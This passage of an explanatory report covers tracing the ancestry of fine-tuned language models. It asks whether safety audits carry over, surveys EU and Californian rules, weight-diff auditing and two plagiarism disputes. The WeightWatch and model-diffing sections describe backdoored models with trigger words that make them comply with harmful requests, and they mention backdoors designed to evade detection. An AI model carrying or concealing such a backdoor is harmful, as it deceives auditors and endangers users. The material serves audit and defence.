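The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five. Whether an audit result carries over also depends on the pass mark. Suppose an auditor passes any model with a rate below 10%. Three of the original models pass, but only seven of their 12 derivatives do. All four derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B fail, because the original passed by less than one percentage point. With a pass mark of 20%, 11 of the 12 derivatives pass. An audit that reports a score is therefore more useful for judging a derivative than one that reports only a pass, because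 the engineer can see how close the original came to failing.

A failed audit doesn't reliably carry over either. Qwen3-4B fails at both pass marks, yet two of its derivatives pass at 10%.

The two highest rates in the table are probably measurement errors. Training on multiple-choice questions taught the Qwen models to answer with a single letter, even when the prompt was a harmful request. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking that a model's answers are coherent before interpreting its safety score.

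The choice of test or judge can reverse the conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. As Llama-3.2-1B trained for longer on Alpaca, Llama Guard classified fewer of its answers as harmful, while a second judge scored it as fulfilling more of the requests. To check whether an audit result still holds, an engineer should therefore repeat the original test with the same prompts, judge and settings.

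SafeLoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) is designed to preserve safety during fine-tuning by estimating which weight changes came from safety training and adjusting updates that conflict with them. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues used it to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, the harmful rate fell from 6.9% to 3.2%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science with reasoning, even the safest version had a higher harmful rate than ordinary fine-tuning (6.6% versus 5.7%) and was about ten percentage points less accurate. A safety result may therefore not survive fine-tuning even if the developer used such a method.

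### The probability that a result carries over

An engineer who is unsure of both the ancestry and the effect of fine-tuning has to combine the two uncertainties. In the tests by Ogawa and colleagues, TRACE-Edge named the right parent 74% of the time when it had the training examples. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a safety property survives one round of fine-tuning 80% of the time. If the named parent passed its audit, the probability that it is the real parent and that the property survived is:

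0.74 × 0.8 ≈ 0.59

If the audited model is a grandparent, both links must be right and the property must survive twice:

0.74² × 0.8² ≈ 0.35

With the accuracy that TRACE-Edge achieved without the training examples, 55.8%, the results would be 0.45 and 0.20.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The audit was right about the ancestor.
- Every link has the same chance of being correct, and every round of fine-tuning has the same chance of preserving the property.
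- These events are independent, so that an error in one link, for example, doesn't make an error in the next more likely.

Under these assumptions, 0.59 and 0.35 are lower bounds on the probability that the model has the property, because the model could also have it for other reasons. If TRACE-Edge named the wrong parent, the real parent might also have been safe, or the model's developer might have added safety training. If 60% of models with a wrongly identified ancestor have the property anyway, the probability rises to 0.59 + 0.26 × 0.6 ≈ 0.75 for one generation and 0.35 + 0.45 × 0.6 ≈ 0.62 for two. A model could also lose the property in one generation and regain it in the next.

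Without assuming independence, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.74 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.54 for one generation and 0.08 for two. The real figure is unlikely to be that low. A heavily altered model is probably both harder to place in a tree and more likely to have lost the property, so the two failures would often affect the same models, leaving more models with neither. But an unreliable audit would lower the estimate. A 10% chance that the auditors missed a problem would reduce it from 0.59 to 0.53.

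The clinic's engineer has the chatbot's weights and can establish its ancestry much more reliably than TRACE. But even certainty about the ancestry would raise the two figures only to 0.8 and 0.64, because the uncertainty about fine-tuning would remain.

### Testing for a flaw or skipping a test

Ancestry can be a reason to run a test or a reason to skip one, and it is usually a better reason to run one. Let *p* be the probability that the chatbot has a flaw, *c* the cost of testing for it and *L* the loss if it goes undetected. If the test is reliable and the clinic can act on the result, testing is worthwhile when:

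*p* > *c*/*L*

If an undetected flaw would cost 100 times as much as the test, the engineer should test whenever the probability of a flaw exceeds 1%. Even weak evidence that the chatbot descends from a flawed model is enough to justify testing. The engineer could justify skipping the test only if they were at least 99% sure that the chatbot doesn't have the flaw, and none of the estimates above is close to that.

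A known flaw is also easier to test for than safety in general. The engineer can enter the string of characters that triggers the flaw, and a single harmful answer proves that the flaw is there. No number of safe answers can prove that the chatbot is safe in every situation.

Ancestry affects the decision most when tests are expensive. In the earlier example, 70% of the base's derivatives and 10% of unrelated models have the flaw. If a test costs 30% as much as the loss it could prevent, the engineer should test a known derivative but not a model known to be unrelated. Someone responsible for hundreds of models could use the same reasoning to decide which to test first.

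Ancestry does sometimes justify skipping a test. If the chatbot's files have the same hashes as the audited model's, the two models are identical, and the audit applies as long as the clinic runs the model under the conditions the auditors tested. Even a small alteration weakens this argument. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments by Kumar and colleagues suggesting that 2-bit quantisation makes models more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit quantisation does.

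### The EU rule on similar models

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a rule for when a model can get lighter scrutiny because it resembles one already considered safe. The Code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the EU's AI Act (CSET, 2025). According to the European Commission, the chapter containing the rule applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The drafters expected it to cover five to fifteen companies, so the clinic and most developers of derivative models fall outside it.

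The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, requires a provider to assess and reduce several "systemic" risks before releasing a model, including the risk that the model will help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. For most risks and evaluation methods, the Code considers it appropriate to give the evaluation team at least 20 business days.

A provider can reduce this work by comparing the new model with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

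- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it also meets three conditions:

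- The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick tests of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The provider can disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that the provider could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

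The provider has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. In return, it doesn't have to arrange an independent external evaluation of that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for a provider's most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that providers don't have to publish summaries for models that qualify as similarly safe. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to learn which models rely on which reference.

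None of the conditions is about descent. A provider could use a separately pretrained model as the reference, even another company's, if the provider has all the information needed to assess that model. A model derived from a safe one still has to pass the same comparison as any other model.

Comparing the models directly is more sensible than relying on descent, but the Code's method has two weaknesses. First, an older model can serve as the reference without having completed the full assessment, simply because it was on the market before July 2025. Second, the quick tests measure capabilities, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without making it more capable. The rule covers weaker refusals only through its condition on other differences, so a provider that hadn't tested the new model's refusals might not know that the model failed that condition. The published evidence on fine-tuning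 is arguably enough by itself to give reasonable grounds for concern, which would oblige the provider to check.

If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because researchers discover a flaw in it, the provider has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it had skipped. That is a long time to leave a possible flaw uninvestigated, but the Code separately requires a provider to update its report within a reasonable time if a serious incident involving "a similar model" materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Ancestry could help show which models to check first, since descendants of the flawed reference model would be obvious candidates.

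### When a modified model needs a new assessment

The EU Code and California's SB 53 both specify when the largest AI companies must reassess or report on a model they have modified. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It covers "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

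| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers new work | Reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks | Release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model |
| Examples of such changes | Further training after pretraining, access to new tools, more computing power while the model runs | None |
| What the company must do | Carry out the full risk assessment and update its report to the AI Office | Publish a transparency report, which for companies with annual revenue above $500 million must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk |
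| Deadline for a deliberate change | Before the changed model reaches the market | Before or at the time of release |
| Reuse of earlier results | Allowed for parts of the model's own earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and through the rule on similar models | No equivalent rule for transparency reports |

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code sets a numerical threshold for how much fine-tuning requires a new assessment. SB 53 requires the larger companies to publish a safety framework explaining how they decide that a model is "substantially modified". The EU Code requires each company's framework to describe the points at which it will run lighter evaluations, which the company can define by criteria such as time, computing power, stage of development or users' access. Two companies could therefore treat the same amount of fine-tuning differently and both comply.

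A template framework from METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, has a separate section on similarly safe models. A useful framework would also specify which changes to a model mean it no longer counts as similarly safe.

A trigger based only on computing power would miss many of the changes that matter for safety. Fraser and colleagues' models changed substantially after training on fewer than 15,000 examples, which takes a tiny fraction of pretraining's computing power. The Code's trigger is better in this respect because it includes changes in a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. SB 53 could do the same, but only if companies choose suitable criteria.

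These rules also focus on extreme harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The harm from a chatbot giving one patient dangerous advice is far below that threshold, so even a complete set of reports on its base model might not cover what the clinic needs to know.

### Auditing only the difference

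If an ancestor has a thorough audit, an auditor can concentrate on what has changed since. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed a method called WeightWatch that does this with the two models' weights. For each of two tables in every layer, it calculates the change from the base:

Δ*W* = *W*<sub>fine-tuned</sub> − *W*<sub>base</sub>

WeightWatch then uses singular value decomposition to split the change into separate patterns, ordered by strength. Each pattern pushes the layer's output in a particular direction. WeightWatch keeps the 20 strongest patterns from each table, or 40 directions per layer, on the theory that they correspond to the main behaviours the model learned in fine-tuning.

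While the model processes ordinary conversations, WeightWatch records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. It then flags any later text whose similarity falls outside that range. For example, if ordinary conversations produced similarities between −0.10 and 0.15 for one direction, it would flag a prompt that produced 0.40. The software can also remove that direction from the activations, which moves the model's behaviour back towards the base's.

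False alarms become rarer as the ranges widen. If *n* conversations come from the same source, the latest has at most about a 2/*n* chance of setting a new minimum or maximum for a given direction, so the chance of a false alarm across *t* directions is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 conversations. The actual rate can fall faster, because one unusual conversation often sets new limits for several directions at once.

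Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the responses to prompts containing the trigger, with false-alarm rates below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. They attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and so widened the range that counted as normal.

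These results are for monitoring a model in use. Finding a backdoor before release is harder, because WeightWatch can reveal only behaviours that appear in the texts the auditor gives the model. In an open-ended audit, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and examined those that produced the most extreme values. They found signs that developers had trained the models on emoji, step-by-step mathematics and prompts for an image generator. The same procedure would miss a backdoor unless one of the conversations happened to contain its trigger.

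An auditor without access to the weights can compare the models' predictions. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) gave a fine-tuned model and its base the same ordinary web text. At each point in the text, they calculated how much fine-tuning had raised the score of every possible next token, then found which tokens most often had the largest increases. A model fine-tuned on false information about baking gave higher scores to words such as "cake" even in unrelated text. The method requires a shared tokenizer, which most derivatives and their bases have.

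In a model with deliberately planted hidden biases, a single pass of Diff Mining found words related to about a third of them. That gives an auditor a useful start, but a method that misses two-thirds of the biases can't show that a model has none. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports a similar problem. Two comparison methods detected that fine-tuning had led a Qwen model to give harmful advice, but neither detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was female. The differences they reported for Gemma were real but were side effects of the training.

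Some methods look for a particular kind of change. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares a model's weight changes with examples from harmful and harmless fine-tuning. It detects backdoors well only when it has examples of similar attacks, so it could miss an unfamiliar one. An attacker could also design a backdoor to evade a known detection method, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes this case in its tests.

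All these methods depend on ancestry in a way the EU rule does not, because the auditor has to choose the right model to subtract. WeightWatch can work on a model's weights alone, but its results then range from perfect detection to little better than chance. The auditor doesn't need to know every step in the lineage. If the audited model is the chatbot's grandparent, subtracting its weights from the chatbot's gives the combined changes from both generations, which are the changes made since the audit. Subtracting a sibling's weights would instead mix the chatbot's changes with the sibling's.

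Subtraction also removes whatever the two models share, including any flaw that the chatbot inherited unchanged. The flaw in the clinic's example was already in the base model, so an audit of the difference would probably miss it, and the engineer would have to test for it directly.

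## Who answers for a derivative

Suppose the clinic's engineer enters the string of characters and the chatbot gives harmful instructions. One party may have caused the flaw, another may be able to fix it, and a third may be legally responsible.

The base model's developer probably caused the flaw but can't repair the clinic's copy. Chang and colleagues point out that the publisher of an open model may be unable to access or update a deployment. The clinic didn't create the flaw, but it can patch the chatbot, replace it or switch it off. Whoever fine-tuned the model could repeat the work on the repaired base, if they still have the data. Legal responsibility depends on each party's duties under law and contract, so it can fall on someone who neither caused the flaw nor can remove it.

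Lineage inference mainly helps find the cause of the flaw. It can show how the flaw could have reached the chatbot, but the engineer also has to test the base model. If the base model doesn't have the flaw, somebody introduced it later.

### The EU rule on modified models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. One duty is to give technical documentation to businesses that build on the model. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines that explain when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider.

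The test is whether the modification causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the criterion that the Commission uses as an indication:

computing power used for the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original model

A modifier often can't find out or estimate how much computation went into training the original model. In that case, the guidelines use a third of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> if it doesn't.

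Few derivatives come close to the one-third mark. When a developer trains all of a model's weights, the computing power used is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. One Qwen coding model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens beyond Qwen2.5, whose pretraining used about 18 trillion, so it reached 31%, just short of a third. The threshold wouldn't apply to it anyway, because Alibaba made both models. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the guidelines treat later training by the original provider, however extensive, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

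Orrick explains that once a modifier becomes a provider, its duties cover only the modification. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025) notes that the original provider may have duties at the same time.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It has some discretion in applying the one-third criterion. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a case-by-case assessment in which the Commission generally presumes that a change above one third is significant, so a smaller one could still qualify.

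Like any trigger based only on computing power, the criterion can miss changes that matter for safety, including merges, which need almost no computing. It can also miss changes that build up along a chain of derivatives. Suppose one developer adds training equal to 25% of the base's computing power, and a second adds a further 10% to the resulting model. Their combined training exceeds a third of the base's computing power, although neither developer exceeds it alone.

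The account holder who fine-tuned the clinic's chatbot is therefore very unlikely to be a provider under this test. The base model's developer still has its duties for the base model. Who would compensate an injured patient depends instead on product liability, medical regulation and contracts.

### How licence terms follow a derivative

A licence gives permission to use, alter and share a model on certain conditions. Anyone who publishes a derivative needs permission from everyone who holds rights in its ancestors, so conditions accumulate along the lineage. A later developer can add conditions but can't cancel earlier ones. For example, if one parent's licence forbids commercial use, the merged model can't be sold, even if the other parent's licence allows it.

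Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence, allows developers to sell derivatives and set their own terms for the parts they add. They must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed. A derivative of a permissively licensed model can still have more restrictive terms. The South Korean company Upstage built SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct on Mistral 7B, which Mistral released under Apache 2.0. The European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* entry lists the derivative under Meta's community licence and a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. The extra restrictions presumably came from other material that Upstage used.

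Laufer and colleagues found that derivative models tend to have more permissive licences than the models they were built from, often in violation of the original terms. The clinic might therefore obey the licence on its chatbot's model card and still breach the base model's licence. A court might not enforce the base model's licence, though, because it isn't settled whether copyright protects weights.

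A base model's licence more readily imposes obligations on the users of a derivative than it makes the base model's developer responsible to them. Under Apache 2.0, the licensor provides the work "as is", without warranty, so far as the law allows. Being bound by the base model's licence doesn't give a clinic the right to a repaired model.

### Pangu and Qwen

On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub about the origins of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) alleges that Huawei "upcycled" Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B into a larger model and then trained it further.

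The method measures how widely the attention weights vary within each layer, then correlates those measurements between two models. Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four types of attention table, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models in the comparison scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family between 0.4 and 0.9. Yoon and colleagues found similar patterns in the feed-forward tables, and showed that the attention pattern had survived in one model that Alibaba was known to have upcycled.

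A second piece of evidence was the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab also said it had used some open-source code and had licensed and marked it properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Neither report mentions training logs or saved checkpoints. The analysis disappeared from GitHub, though a copy remained in the Internet Archive. The dispute ended without a finding either way.

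The correlation of 0.927 was weaker evidence of shared ancestry than it seemed. Chen and colleagues later found that the same method could give a higher score to two models with separate origins. Twelve models were too few to show how high an unrelated pair could score. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so a match across dozens of layers is much less surprising than a match across dozens of independent measurements.

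However, the result doesn't clear Huawei, because the method often misses derivatives that have had long further pretraining, and upcycling could also lower a derivative's score. The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused Qwen code, which Apache 2.0 allows and which fits Huawei's statement, but it doesn't show that Huawei reused the weights.

Alibaba had released Qwen2.5 14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, so Huawei could lawfully have built on the weights if it kept the notices. The serious part of the plagiarism allegation was therefore that Huawei had falsely described the model as trained from scratch.

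Huawei would still have its own responsibility for Pangu if the accusation were true. It reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and Pangu uses about as many weights per token as Qwen2.5 14B. That training would have taken far more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, so Huawei would probably count as a provider under the EU's test.

### Solar and GLM

The dispute over Solar Open 100B lasted three days. Upstage had entered the model in a South Korean government competition to develop national AI models, which required entrants to train from scratch. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the AI company Sionic AI, claimed that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko had found that some of the two models' LayerNorm weights were 96.8%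 similar. LayerNorm weights are short lists of scale factors that keep the numbers inside a model within a steady range.

Upstage held a public session the next day for about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 watching online at once, DigitalToday reported. The company showed its training logs and checkpoints. According to KoreaTechDesk, the model's error had started high and fallen gradually, as it should when training starts from random weights. Upstage also said that only about 80,000 of the 196,000 tokens in Solar's vocabulary, or 41%, appeared in GLM's. It acknowledged reusing some open-source code for running the model and updated the wording of its licence notice.

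Ko apologised on 3 January for publishing the claim ["without more rigorously verifying the basis"], in DigitalToday's translation.

Cosine similarity was the misleading statistic. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and remain positive, so any two lists of them have a high cosine similarity. The lists 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 have a cosine similarity of 98.7%, even though one rises and the other falls. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them gives the Pearson correlation, which is −1 for these lists.

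Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* applied this correction to the company's own evidence:

| Pair | Relationship | Average cosine similarity | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned version of GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Solar and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE | Developed separately | 0.99 | 0.02 |

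By the original measure, Solar was closer to a Microsoft model than to GLM, the model it had supposedly copied. Solar's layers were also almost as similar to the wrong GLM layers as to the matching ones, with average cosine similarities of 0.94 and 0.95.

A near-zero correlation between two models' LayerNorm weights is strong evidence against light fine-tuning, but it can't exclude every kind of descent, because a developer can easily replace these few weights. Yoon and colleagues had avoided them for that reason. Sionic AI accepts that LayerNorm weights alone can't determine whether one model descends from another, and recommends further tests with HuRef and REEF.

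Upstage's defence included a weak statistic too. The company said the disputed weights made up about 0.0004% of the model and the other 99.9996% was completely different. The first figure is about right, since two lists of 4,096 numbers in each of 48 layers come to roughly 390,000 out of 100 billion. But Ko had not compared the remaining weights, and how many there are doesn't show whether they match. KoreaTechDesk then reported the 0.0004% as the share of weights the two models had in common.

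Upstage advanced to the competition's second round on 15 January. The judges included ten outside specialists who reviewed the entrants' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

Another entrant, Naver Cloud, failed in the same round, and in its case a cosine similarity correctly indicated copying. An analysis found 99.51% similarity between the image-processing part of Naver's model and the equivalent part of a Qwen model. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports that Naver admitted using the Qwen component. Most weights are spread around zero, unlike LayerNorm weights, so a similarity this high is very unlikely without copying. The licence allowed Naver to use the component, but the ministry disqualified the company because the competition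 required newly initialised weights.

### How much proof each use needs

The right standard of proof depends on what happens if the inference is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the link is real, *G* the good done by acting on a real link, and *H* the harm done by acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or:

*p* > *H* / (*G* + *H*)

The table applies this rule to three uses, with invented values for the harm.

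| Use | Harm of acting on a false link | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Warning users about a possible flaw | One-twentieth of the good done | 5% |
| Making a licence claim | Equal to the good done | 50% |
| Imposing a legal penalty | Ten times the good done | 91% |

The middle row resembles the usual standard in English and American civil cases, where a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not.

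The probability that an accusation is wrong depends on how common derivatives are, not only on the test's false-positive rate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 models advertised as trained from scratch secretly descend from a certain base model. A test that finds 95% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of other models would flag 95 derivatives and 99 other models. A flagged model would have a 49% chance of being a derivative, which is more than enough for a warning but not enough for a licence claim. If the false-positive rate were one in a million, the chance would exceed 99.9%. Zhu and colleagues' original test can reach rates that low under the right conditions.

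Those figures also assume that nobody has adjusted the test to get a match. *SELF* (2025) shows that an accuser can do this with HuRef, which compares models using a chosen set of tokens. Searching for tokens that maximised the score made Qwen1.5 7B look highly similar to the unrelated Llama 2 7B. *SELF* promotes a rival method, but its attack shows why an accuser shouldn't be free to choose the inputs. A poor measure can also mislead an honest accuser. *FNF* (2026) confirms that the measure REEF uses gives high scores to clearly unrelated models.

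A plausible link to the base model is enough to justify a warning if the warning is modest. The base model's developer could tell users that a model may have the flaw and give them the test for it, without accusing anyone of copying. Developers should still have some evidence of a link before warning users, because too many false warnings would lead users to ignore them.

To make a licence claim, a claimant has to show that two models are related, which came from which, which licence applied to the version used and which condition the developer broke. *DistDNA* (2026), which presents a fingerprint based on a model's answers, recommends that any consequential use be backed by documents or evidence from the weights, and come with a calibrated estimate of uncertainty and a way to contest the result. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool helps by printing the range of scores for unrelated models beside each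 result. Both the Pangu and Solar accusations would have looked weaker next to a good set of such scores.

Before imposing a penalty, an authority should also have an independent laboratory repeat the analysis with a test chosen in advance, and let the developer respond with its own records. Even then, proof of descent doesn't establish an offence, because a licence may permit others to build on a model, as Alibaba's and Zhipu's licences did for the models in these two disputes.

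South Korea's competition put the burden of proof on the developer. The Asia Business Daily reported that entrants who used open-source components had to show that they had reset the weights and retrained them on their own data. That is reasonable when a company is asking for public support and holds all the records. The same burden would be much harder to justify when deciding whether to fine a developer, because a small one that had lost its logs could be punished for poor record-keeping instead of copying.

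### Records made at the time

Upstage's records were far more direct evidence about the accusation than any comparison of weights could have been. A model bill of materials, which lists what went into a model, could make such evidence routine. Chang and colleagues suggest that it include base models, merges, major datasets, the models that generated data or scored answers, licences, and anyone who can still access or update the model.

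Software companies already keep similar lists, partly to find every product affected by a faulty component. A model's dependencies are harder to list. SecurityWeek's *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* explains that they are embedded in the weights and don't appear in a manifest file. A model's bill of materials is therefore complete only if its author knows all the dependencies and reports them honestly.

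Signed training records offer stronger evidence. A developer could make them in four steps:

1. Before training, record the random seed, the code and hashes of the training data.
2. During training, save checkpoints at regular intervals and record a hash of each. Every entry also includes a hash of the previous entry, so changing one would break the rest of the chain.
3. Sign each entry with a private cryptographic key and lodge it with an outside organisation that adds the date.
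4. In a dispute, let an auditor rerun training between two checkpoints and check that the result matches, allowing for small differences between machines.

A signature proves who made a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true. The rerun tests whether it was true, at least for the stretch the auditor chooses. A recorded seed adds another check, because traces of a model's random starting weights can survive pretraining. If a developer claimed to have started from a certain seed but had copied another model, the released weights should lack the expected traces.

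Records and inference fail in different situations:

| Situation | Inference from weights | Bill of materials | Signed training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hides the parent | Often finds it if the parent's weights are available | Omits it | A rerun from the claimed starting point should fail |
| The parent has been deleted | Can't identify it without a saved fingerprint | Names it | Preserve its hash |
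| The model learned from another model's text | Usually misses the teacher | Names the teacher if the developer knew of it | Identify the text used, but not necessarily its source |
| Someone alters the model after release | May detect the relationship to the original | Out of date until someone adds the change | Show that the file no longer matches, but not what changed |
| Nobody kept records during training | Still works | Someone can only reconstruct it afterwards | Don't exist |

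The clinic's chatbot falls into the last row, so its engineer has to infer the model's ancestry. For its next model, the clinic could require the supplier to provide a bill of materials and a hash of the weights as a condition of purchase. The clinic could then check the claimed parent against the weights before use, and the supplier would know whom to contact if a flaw were found in that parent.
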